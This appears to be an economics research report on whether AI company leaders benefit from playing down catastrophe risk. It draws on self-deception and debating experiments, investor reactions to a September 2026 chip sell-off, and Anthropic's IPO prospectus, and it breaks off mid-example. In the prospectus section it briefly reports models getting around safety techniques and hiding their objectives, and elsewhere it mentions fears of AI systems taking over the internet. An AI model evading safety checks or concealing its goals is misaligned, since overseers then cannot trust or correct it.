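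The gain from self-deception itself was probably small. Expecting to persuade others raised private confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each extra point of confidence raised an interviewer's estimate by about a third of a point. Self-deception would therefore have raised the interviewers' estimates by only 1 or 2 points.

In some sessions, interviewers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. The theory implies that sincere confidence should help more with trained interviewers, but it didn't seem to help at all. Very few people in these sessions saw a misleading ball, so the result is hard to interpret.

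In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) tested written persuasion. They gave 600 online participants a general-knowledge quiz with 30 scored questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their score and rank. The other half made the estimates first. Before either task, some participants could choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. The researchers repeated this version with 100 students in a laboratory.

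| | Estimated first | Wrote the essay first |
|---|---|---|
| Online: average error about own score | 1.4 questions too low | 0.6 too low |
| Online: average error about own rank | 19 points too high | 23 points too high |
| Online: correct answers among the ten they checked | 67% | 80% |
| Laboratory: average error about own score | 1.6 questions too low | 1.3 too high |
| Laboratory: correct answers among the ten they checked | 62% | 75% |

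Online, people who wrote the essay first were less modest about their scores, but they were overconfident only in the laboratory. The feedback people chose may help to explain the difference. Online, the essay writers checked a representative sample of their answers, while people aiming for accuracy checked the ones they were more likely to have got wrong. In the laboratory, the essay writers' choices made them look about 12 points better than they were.

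More confident writers were also more persuasive. Among the participants who chose their own feedback, each extra question a writer thought she had got right raised the reviewers' average guess by about 0.6 questions. This estimate combines both samples, and the online result was not significant by itself. It also assumes that writing the essay first made it more persuasive only by changing the writer's beliefs, but people who had just tried to judge their scores accurately might have written more cautiously for other reasons.

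### Debaters who argue a side chosen at random

A leader who says AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is making a claim about the world and only partly about her own ability. Schwardmann and colleagues' debating study is closer to this case. Debating competitions assign sides at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments and paid them for accurate answers.

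After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that supported it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result.

Debaters were still biased after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, with a gap of 5 points for factual beliefs and 8 points for confidence. Most of the factual gap remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence.

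These gaps are between people arguing opposite sides. Neutral judges gave answers in between, and the researchers conclude that both sides had moved by similar amounts. Arguing one side therefore seems to shift a belief by around 3 or 4 points, which is small for someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% but large for someone who puts it at 5%. But debaters argue a side for an hour, while a company's leader may do so for years, and no experiment shows how the effect builds up.

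The study provides only weak evidence that self-persuasion is useful. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side received slightly higher scores, but this result was only marginally significant. Debaters also thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14% of the bias in their factual beliefs and 44% of the bias in their confidence. Some self-persuasion may therefore be a by-product of looking for arguments on one side, whether or not it makes debaters more convincing.

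The judges at two of the tournaments also predicted the bias fairly well. They expected a 10-point gap in factual beliefs, when the actual gap was 8, and were almost exactly right about confidence. An experienced audience can evidently foresee self-persuasion, though the study doesn't show whether it adjusts for it correctly.

### Status, and what happens when the error comes out

Overconfidence can also raise a person's standing in a group. Soldà and colleagues cite a 2012 series of experiments in which Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident people attained higher status. They also cite a study of 894 schoolboys over two school years, in which boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. Anderson's team also found that a desire for status made people more overconfident.

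These benefits might disappear once others learn the truth. Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore tested this in 2013 by revealing people's real performance to their groups. In three studies, group members still had a positive view of those who had been overconfident.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2019 that the penalty for overconfidence depends on how people express it. Participants judged potential advisers and collaborators, then learned how well those people had performed. Confidence made a good first impression whether people expressed it in words or through their manner. Once participants knew the results, they thought less of people who had made overconfident statements than of cautious people. They still preferred people who had shown confidence only through their manner to cautious people, unless that confidence was clearly tied to a claim that proved false.

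Shareholders may be less forgiving of overconfidence than group members are. In Malmendier and Tate's data, takeover bids hurt the share price more when the chief executive's own trades had already shown overconfidence.

Audiences punish an executive who promises a product by June and misses the date. An executive who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% risks her reputation much less, because several years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even if the real chance were 20%. Only a catastrophe or a serious near miss would clearly embarrass her, and her reputation would hardly matter after a catastrophe.

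### Investors

In *Persuading Investors*, Allen Hu and Song Ma analysed videos of start-up pitches and found that founders with a more passionate and warmer delivery were more likely to get funding. Among the funded companies, however, those with more enthusiastic pitches did worse. This suggests that investors mistake enthusiasm for quality. But the videos don't show what the founders believed, and founders who feigned enthusiasm might have done just as well.

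There is some evidence that selling a product changes the seller's beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research in which financial advisers put their own money into the same underperforming funds they earned commission for selling. They also speculate that founders trying to attract investors may become overconfident, and give the failed blood-testing company Theranos as a possible example.

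A founder who sincerely believes in her company can also impress investors by accepting terms that a bluffer would refuse. Suppose an investor offers her another 5% of the company if she gives up $100,000 in salary. If she secretly thinks the company is worth $1 million, the shares are worth only $50,000 to her and she declines. If she thinks it is worth $5 million, she accepts, and the investor may take this as a good sign. Accepting shows that she believes in the company, but she could still be wrong about its value.

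Investors learn much less from terms like these about a founder's view of catastrophe. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe will make her shares worthless, she values them at only a fifth less than if she thinks there is no chance. She would accept the offer in either case if she expected the company to be worth $5 million without a catastrophe. So investors can't easily tell from her willingness to hold shares whether she means what she says about the risk.

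### Recruits

A leader's conviction can attract staff even if it persuades nobody. In a 2005 model of managerial vision, Eric Van den Steen shows that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course attracts employees who already share them. This agreement motivates employees and helps them coordinate. A founder can gain from this even if those beliefs are wrong, at least until the error harms the company.

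Shared optimism also makes it cheaper to pay people in stock options. Suppose a recruit's options will be worth $1 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. A recruit who is indifferent to risk and puts the chance of success at 30% would give up $300,000 in salary for them. If the real chance is 10%, the options cost the shareholders only $100,000 on average. The company gains $200,000 from the recruit's mistake, whether the founder caused it or hired someone who was already too optimistic.

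Company data fit this account but don't prove it. Kenny Phua, Mandy Tham and Chishen Wei found in 2018 that companies with overconfident chief executives had lower staff turnover and that employees at these companies held more company shares in their benefit plans. But the usual options-based measure of overconfidence picks out companies whose share price has risen, which could also make employees want to stay and hold shares.

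In Van den Steen's argument, strong beliefs help a leader whether or not they are optimistic. A leader who is convinced that AI is dangerous should attract recruits who agree, and they may work harder for her than for someone who dismisses the danger. So whether playing down catastrophe risk helps AI leaders recruit depends on what the people they want to hire already think.

### Regulators

The evidence is thinnest for regulators. None of these experiments involved officials who could demand test results, question a speaker's engineers separately and come back a year later. Officials with those powers have less need to judge whether a speaker seems sincere. But no test result can settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, so officials may still have to rely partly on their impressions of the people they question. The closest comparison is the tournament judges, who were experienced listeners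 with no stake in either side. Sincere belief gave debaters at most a small advantage with these judges.

Sincerity matters more if the claim turns out to be false. Vrij points out that people who believe their own stories aren't lying, and the law often makes the same distinction. In American criminal fraud cases, prosecutors must prove an intent to deceive, so an honest belief is a defence. In 2022 a jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she had fully persuaded herself. Self-deception doesn't provide this defence under rules that make a company pay for harm regardless of what its leaders believed.

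A company can also get many of the benefits without anyone deceiving themselves. It can send an executive who already believes its case to meet officials, much as the owners in the quantity game hired a manager who already overrated demand. The executive won't show signs of lying because she believes what she says, and her colleagues can keep using a more accurate estimate when they make decisions.

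## Whether capital markets reward AI leaders who play down catastrophe risk

An AI leader's low estimate of catastrophe risk, sincere or not, brings in money only if investors respond to it. Investors care how much the company will earn, but they may not care how likely its leader thinks a catastrophe is. If they do care, they may not prefer a low estimate to a high one.

### Four ways investors could respond

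- **They reward low-risk talk.** Leaders who call a catastrophe unlikely raise more money or get better terms, and leaders who warn of one lose out.
- **They reward signs of capability.** Investors want to own the most powerful technology. A warning that it could kill everyone is also a claim that it is powerful, so the warning may attract money.
- **They punish threats to growth.** Talk of catastrophe doesn't bother investors until it threatens sales or construction, for example through a pause in development or a new law.
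- **They ignore catastrophe.** No investment pays out after the end of the world, so the chance of it gives investors no reason to prefer one investment to another.

| What investors do | Effect of a warning by itself | Effect of a credible call for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reward low-risk talk | The company that warns loses value | It loses value, probably more |
| Reward signs of capability | The company that warns gains value | Unclear, since the company looks powerful but may grow more slowly |
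| Punish threats to growth | Little or none | Companies that depend on fast growth lose value, and others may gain |
| Ignore catastrophe | None | Prices change only as far as expected profits do |

Investors could ignore catastrophe risk but still punish threats to growth. A leader would then gain from playing down the risk only if doing so made a slowdown or a strict law less likely.

### Why extinction may not affect share prices

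Suppose an investor has 100 to put into either AI shares or government bonds for a year.

| What happens | AI shares are worth | Bonds are worth |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies thrive | 180 | 105 |
| AI companies disappoint | 60 | 105 |
| An AI disaster ruins the AI companies and nobody else | 0 | 105 |
| A catastrophe kills everyone | Nothing | Nothing |

If AI companies are equally likely to thrive or disappoint, and neither disaster can happen, AI shares are worth 120 on average and bonds 105. A 20% chance that everyone dies lowers these averages to 96 and 84, but AI shares are still worth about 14% more, so the investor still buys them. If there is instead a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins only the AI companies, AI shares average 96 and bonds stay at 105, so she buys bonds. She therefore has a financial reason to ask about accidents she would survive, but not about extinction.

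Investors who expect human extinction also can't profit from being right. A contract that pays ten times its price after extinction is worthless to the buyer, so these investors don't push share prices down by betting on it. A very large investor might still refuse to fund a dangerous project because refusing would make a catastrophe less likely, but a small shareholder's choice makes almost no difference.

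However, the chance of extinction should affect how much people save. Someone who normally lends at 4%, and comes to think there is a 1% chance each year that everyone will die, would now want about 5%. Björkegren (2026) explains in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that long-term interest rates should therefore rise if people expect either extinction or such abundance that saving becomes pointless.

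Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term American bond yields had instead fallen around major AI releases, by a total of about 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. Taken at face value, this means investors came to think both extremes less likely. Björkegren added models that anyone can download to the analysis and found an overall effect close to zero. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the typical release of a downloadable one. Bond prices therefore give no clear sign that investors have come to think extinction more likely.

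### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development of their most capable models. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) describes his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI systems could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down. Share prices on the following Monday show how investors reacted.

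| Group | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | ASML −7.25%, Micron −5.25%, Broadcom −4.77%, Nvidia −3.36% |
| Large buyers of chips | Alphabet +3.08%, Meta +2.73%, Microsoft +2.03%, Amazon −1.25% |
| Cybersecurity companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta, each +12% to +14% |
| The wider market | S&P 500 −0.48%, Nasdaq Composite −0.56% |

The chip companies' figures come from 郑's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), which puts Nvidia's loss of market value at $176.6 billion. The figures for the large buyers come from 第一财经's *美股收跌* (2026), published minutes after trading ended. 东方财富网's *全球市场* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell by nearly 6%.

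The idea that investors punish threats to growth best explains this split. Nvidia earns money when other companies build data centres, while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay for them. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who argued that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. A company that earns 100 a year from its data centres and spends 80 on new ones keeps 20. If it cut that spending to 10, it would keep 90 without selling anything more. Another analyst, Dan Ives, suggested that Meta and others could use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

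If investors had simply become more afraid of a catastrophe, they would have had no reason to buy Alphabet while selling Nvidia. The gains in cybersecurity shares show that they took some dangers seriously, but investors would survive an attack on the internet, and security companies could profit from it.

Nvidia lost market value on 14 September even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a public event that day that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. His words may have limited the fall, but growth mattered more to investors. In late August, after forecasting revenue growth of about 70%, Nvidia had gained $441.5 billion in market value in a day, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September.

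The main weakness of this test is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. The prices show what investors thought a slowdown would do to other companies, but not how they would treat a leader who called for one. Shares in Musk's Tesla fell by 1.77%, but Tesla is mainly a carmaker, so the fall is little evidence of that either.

### Other news, and the days around the sell-off

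Investors had other news to react to that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists rising oil prices, a 30-year government bond yield of 5.38%, worrying inflation figures from the previous Friday, and an 88% chance, based on market prices, that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield reached 5% for the first time in almost three years. Higher interest rates usually hurt fast-growing companies, so they may have deepened the fall in chip shares, but they don't explain why Alphabet and Microsoft rose.

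Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public until 2027. The delay is harder to separate from the slowdown, because a company that raises money later may buy fewer chips in the meantime.

Chip shares had also been volatile all summer. *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) covers a slump in June. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) attributes a two-day fall at the start of July to investors moving their money into software companies. A fall of nearly 6% was therefore large but not exceptional for 2026, and chip shares had fallen further without any call for a slowdown.

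Some of the losses soon reversed. Chip shares regained ground early on Tuesday, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). The wider market fell again that day, with the Nasdaq down 0.84%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes the fall to fears about interest rates. By Friday's close, the Nasdaq was up 0.72% for the week and the S&P 500 was down 0.08%, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*. The chip index rose 2.78% on Friday, less than half of its Monday loss.

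The fall may have been limited partly because investors doubted a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS saw a significant new risk for chipmakers but didn't expect a drastic slowdown, because the leading AI companies had recently committed to large investments in infrastructure. Suppose a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 40%. If investors raised their estimate of its likelihood from 5% to 13%, the share price would fall by about 3%. So investors could have expected a real slowdown to be very costly even though the fall was modest.

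The week before is a rough comparison, because Anthropic employees warned of extinction that week but their chief executive did not call for a slowdown. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts whether investors cared. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P answered "No" and said the question didn't come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the investment firm Siebert, worried far more about operational and security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, which lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

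These answers fit the payoff table well, since a faulty update loses money only for one company's shareholders. But analysts' descriptions of what investors think are weaker evidence than what investors do. Nvidia's shares also fell by about 5% in the four trading days before 14 September, so the comparison doesn't rule out some effect from the earlier warnings.

### Anthropic sells shares and warns of extinction

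Two months later, Anthropic's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) tested how investors treat a company that warns of catastrophe. Anthropic had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Days later, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global competitors agreed. The company was then worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

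In its prospectus, made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

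Anthropic made equally strong claims about the benefits. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's prediction that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. A reader who took both claims seriously would conclude that the product was dangerous but also very powerful.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic's offering, on 19 November, was the largest on record.

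This is strong evidence against the claim that a leader has to play down catastrophe risk to raise a lot of money. It is much weaker evidence about whether warnings help or hurt, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. Suppose a company that has issued warnings sells its shares for $90 each. Without the warnings, it could have charged $100 if they lowered the price by 10%, or about $82 if they raised it by 10%. Outsiders see only the $90 price, so they cannot tell which happened.

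Several other things could explain the demand. Anthropic's sales were growing fast, and investors who wanted to own a leading AI developer couldn't yet buy shares in OpenAI. Anthropic needed to attract only investors willing to overlook the warnings, and there were evidently enough of them. Amodei's estimate of the risk was already public, so investors can't have learned much about the company's attitude from the prospectus.

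Before the offering, some commentators expected Anthropic's sense of mission to affect its share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, published a scorecard that gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 but said the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, depending on who would control the company and whether the founders would have extra votes. It also warned that dependence on too few computing suppliers could lower the share price. These concerns about control and costs could also apply to a company that was optimistic about AI risk.

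### Which AI risks affect share returns

A single day or a single offering has too many possible explanations. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looks for a pattern across ten years of American share returns, in four steps:

1. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and some kind of risk.
2. A statistical program sorted the articles into 18 recurring topics. Shen kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk and matched them to seven broad kinds of risk on a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
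3. For each kind of risk that the topics covered, Shen measured the amount of news each day and how strongly each company's shares moved when that amount changed unexpectedly.
4. Shen then checked whether shares that moved more with the news earned different returns from shares that moved less. If they did, investors were demanding compensation for the risk, and economists would say that it was "priced".

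Four kinds of risk gave usable measures: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation risk was reliably priced. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the shares that moved most closely with news about misinformation earned about 0.5% a month more than those that moved least with it, or 6% to 7% a year.

The label is misleading, though, because news in this category peaked mainly when governments were making AI policy, such as when the European Union was passing its AI Act or the American president issued executive orders. Shen suggests that more of this news usually meant clearer policy. Companies that invest heavily do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding their shares. If this is right, investors want to be compensated for uncertainty about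 regulation, which fits the idea that they worry about threats to growth.

Shen's results don't show whether investors care about catastrophe. Catastrophe would fall mainly under system safety, which Shen could not test because the news topics gave no active measure of it or of two other kinds of risk. Shen had expected system safety to matter little to returns so far, because most technical failures hurt one company at a time and investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. Concern about extinction would be hard to detect with this method in any case, because extinction would make all shares equally worthless and so gives investors no reason to demand a higher return from one company than from another.

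### What companies tell investors about AI harm

Companies' risk disclosures are another indication of what matters to investors, because companies registered with the US SEC must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared such disclosures with harm that AI had caused, using 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could check whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did afterwards.

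In half of these cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democracy. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not before changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

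Allmendinger and colleagues explain this by who can make the company pay. A failed product loses customers, and a person who suffers discrimination can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over damage to democracy. This suggests that companies tell investors about harm to outsiders mainly when it will cost the company money. Anthropic's warning about the risk to humanity is unusual in this respect, though the company also described how a catastrophe would affect its insurance.

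A company can also have a selfish reason to warn. It may face legal claims if it leaves out an important risk. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, also found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Some warnings may therefore protect the share price, whatever investors think of the technology.

### Whether doom sells

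Some critics think that warnings promote a company's products as well as protect the company. Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or describing its products as so good that they are dangerous. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. By this reasoning, AI that could do that can surely also handle routine office tasks such as answering emails.

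Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, made the argument more concrete. He told Peck that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so spending that was optional becomes unavoidable. He thought a company selling shares would want exactly this kind of attention. The jump in cybersecurity shares on 14 September supports his point about spending, since investors evidently expected more of it to go to protection. It doesn't show that the AI developers who issued the warnings would receive the money.

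In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the warnings are not a marketing plan, because experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI's dangers. Others risked large sums when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

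Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said publicly that he worried about companies racing one another and neglecting safety. Alexander adds that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" business plans.

This is good evidence about where the warnings came from, but Serazio's argument doesn't depend on anyone planning them, since he says they are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". A founder could have feared AI for years before she had anything to sell, and her fear could still impress investors. If it did, they would fund more founders like her, and the industry would end up with many leaders who warn sincerely and profit from it.

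There is little evidence that investors reward AI leaders who play down catastrophe risk. It consists mostly of analysts' opinions and one successful offering, and the people who bought Anthropic's shares may have been attracted by its growth.

### Political costs

Warnings could also cost investors money by prompting governments to act. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors fear talk of doom could lead the White House to take part of an AI company and dilute everyone else's holdings. If a government took a tenth of a $1 trillion company without paying, the other shareholders would lose $100 billion. Warnings that raised the chance of this by 5 percentage points would cost them $5 billion on average, or 0.5% of the company's value. By comparison, Nvidia lost more than 3% of its value on 14 September alone.

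Anthropic's prospectus listed nationalisation and the company's dispute with the Pentagon among its risks. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and make customers hesitate. The dispute shows that acting on a safety concern can harm a company, and it may do much more harm than stating one.

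These costs give even investors who never think about extinction a reason to like leaders who play down risk. A leader who convinces officials that AI is safe may prevent a law that would slow her company down. Investors could also have a reason to like warnings. Alexander describes a popular theory that AI companies warn of danger so that governments will trust only a few large, well-connected companies and ban the rest. Such rules would hurt most developers but might make the favoured ones more valuable.

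### Founders who dismiss the risk

Leaders who dismiss the risk can raise money too. Yann LeCun, who shared the computing award with Hinton, says he isn't worried about AI destroying humanity, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anthropic was worth more than 300 times as much in June, but that difference is almost no evidence of how investors view the two leaders' opinions on risk. Anthropic is an established company with large sales, and LeCun's scientific reputation would attract investors whatever he thought about extinction.

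Investors also kept funding developers that had not joined the call for a slowdown. Roytburg notes that the Chinese company Z.AI raised another $5 billion on the weekend of Amodei's essay. But its investors may have wanted to back a company that would keep growing while others paused, whatever its leaders thought about catastrophe.

A fair comparison would need founders with similar products, sales and reputations who differ in what they say about risk. Researchers could send investors otherwise identical pitches, with the founder putting the chance of catastrophe at 1% in some and 20% in others, and count the replies. To find out why the estimate affected replies, they would also need to vary how powerful the founder says the product is and whether she would support a slowdown. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether investors turned down the worried founder because of her estimate itself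 or because they feared she would stop building.

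## How rewarded optimism becomes and stays sincere

Suppose a founder raises more money by telling investors that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Arguing this may lower her own estimate of the risk by a few points, much as preparing a speech shifted the debaters' beliefs. But she will keep seeing test results, hearing about accidents and talking to colleagues, and if her estimate is too low, this evidence should push it back up. It may not if she finds the belief comforting, misremembers the evidence, or works with people who are in denial too.

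### Optimism that feels good

People enjoy looking forward to good things and dread bad ones. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest on average, counting both anticipation and results. With two periods, a person's well-being is

½ × (the payoff she expects) + ½ × (the payoff she gets on average)

Optimism raises what she expects but lowers what she gets, because she makes worse decisions.

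Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor can stake any share of her wealth on heads at even odds. If doubling her wealth is as good to her as halving it is bad, her best stake is 20% of her wealth. The table gives payoffs in points, each worth about as much to her as a 1% gain in wealth.

| Her belief in heads | She stakes | She expects | She gets on average | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
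| 60% (correct) | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 82% | 64% | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 49.5 | −53.6 | −2.1 |

A belief of 62% would raise what she expects by 0.9 points and lower what she gets by less than 0.1. The small error helps by making her feel good, whereas in the capacity game it helped by making a rival retreat. But well-being peaks at a belief of about 82%, which is far from the truth, and a bettor who believes that will steadily lose her money.

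In this model, only the harm from bad decisions limits optimism, so nothing limits it when a person's decisions don't depend on the belief. The limit returns when she can do something about a danger. Brunnermeier and Parker describe a worker with an uncertain income who is happiest being optimistic about it. But if the risk is large and he is offered fair insurance, he does better to recognise the risk and insure against it. An AI leader who is convinced that rivals will build dangerous systems whatever she does resembles the worker without insurance, since worrying would make her miserable and, she thinks, wouldn't make anyone safer.

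In the model, any change in behaviour that optimism causes is a disadvantage. If investors pay for optimism, it has a further benefit, and the belief that makes a person happiest is further from the truth.

People in the model don't know that they are biased. In one example, they keep earning less than they expected, blame bad luck, and remain too optimistic about the years ahead. The theory identifies the belief that would make someone happiest, but doesn't specify how she comes to hold it. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that one way is by remembering good outcomes better than bad ones.

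### Store managers who misremember their rankings

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) tested this at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the company ranks its store managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a review by a regional manager. The ranking determines a bonus, typically worth 22% of a manager's base salary for the quarter. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses it with a superior.

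The study took place in late 2015 with 239 managers. They predicted which fifth of the ranking they would be in for that quarter and earned about $22 if they were right. They also recalled their rank in the second quarter, which they had learned about two months earlier, and earned $1.50 if they came within ten places. The researchers promised not to show the company anyone's answers.

A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth. Overall, 47% finished in a lower fifth than they had predicted and 17% in a higher one. Unbiased people can make such errors too, so Huffman and colleagues used eight quarters of past results to work out what each manager should have predicted. Of the 77 managers in this comparison, 48% were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Experience didn't seem to help. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted correctly about 35%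 of the time, and newer managers about 36%.

Their memories were biased in the same direction. When asked about the second quarter, 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than their actual one, and 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. The best performers remembered their ranks quite accurately, as you would expect if people misremember mainly when the truth is unwelcome. Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about their next result.

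The managers might have known something about their stores that past rankings didn't show. Huffman and colleagues estimated what private information would best explain the predictions, but even allowing for this, 43% of managers were too optimistic and 25% too pessimistic. When they allowed for biased memory instead, the figures were 24% and 23%. This fits much better, but partly because they assigned each manager whichever type of memory best matched the manager's prediction. The link between memory and optimism also doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a wish to think well of oneself could cause both.

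Overconfident managers ranked no better or worse than others in later quarters, with higher profits but lower customer service scores. Their optimism therefore lasted without a clear reward or penalty. A founder whose optimism attracts funding would have an extra motive to remember selectively, but this study can't show how strong that motive is.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people tend to forget bad news about themselves. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback wore off. According to Huffman and colleagues, the participants remembered their feedback accurately at first but not a month later. *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?* reports that people recall good feedback better than bad even in a low mood, so cheerfulness alone doesn't explain the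 pattern. However, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, in *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, followed people for a week after feedback on verbal and maths skills and concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well.

People can also remember bad news but forget how reliable it was. In *The motivated memory of noise*, experimenters gave participants a message about their relative intelligence and kept reminding them of it. Participants who got bad news described the message as less informative if nobody reminded them how informative it was. Suppose someone thinks she has a 50% chance of being above average, and a test that is right 80% of the time indicates that she isn't. She should lower her estimate to 20%, but if she remembers the test as right only 60% of the time, she will lower it only to 40%. An AI leader who can't forget that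 a model failed a safety test might similarly come to remember the test as unreliable.

### Denial that spreads among colleagues

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, shows how a founder's colleagues can reinforce her optimism instead of correcting it. In his model, everyone in a group sees the same bad news, and each person either accepts it or puts it out of mind. Denial can spread even though nobody learns from anyone else or wants to conform, because one person's denial can make the truth worse for the others, and so more tempting to deny.

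Suppose two colleagues share a project. If the project is sound, each one's work creates 10 in value, which they split equally. If it is unsound, each one's work destroys 10, and they split the loss. Whoever works also loses 1 in either case. Each colleague also feels pleasure or dread now, worth half of what she expects to gain or lose later. Then news arrives showing that the project is unsound. Anyone who accepts the news stops working, while anyone who denies it keeps working and expects both of them to do well.

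| | Her colleague accepts the news | Her colleague denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts it** | 0 | −7.5 |
| **She denies it** | −1 | −6 |

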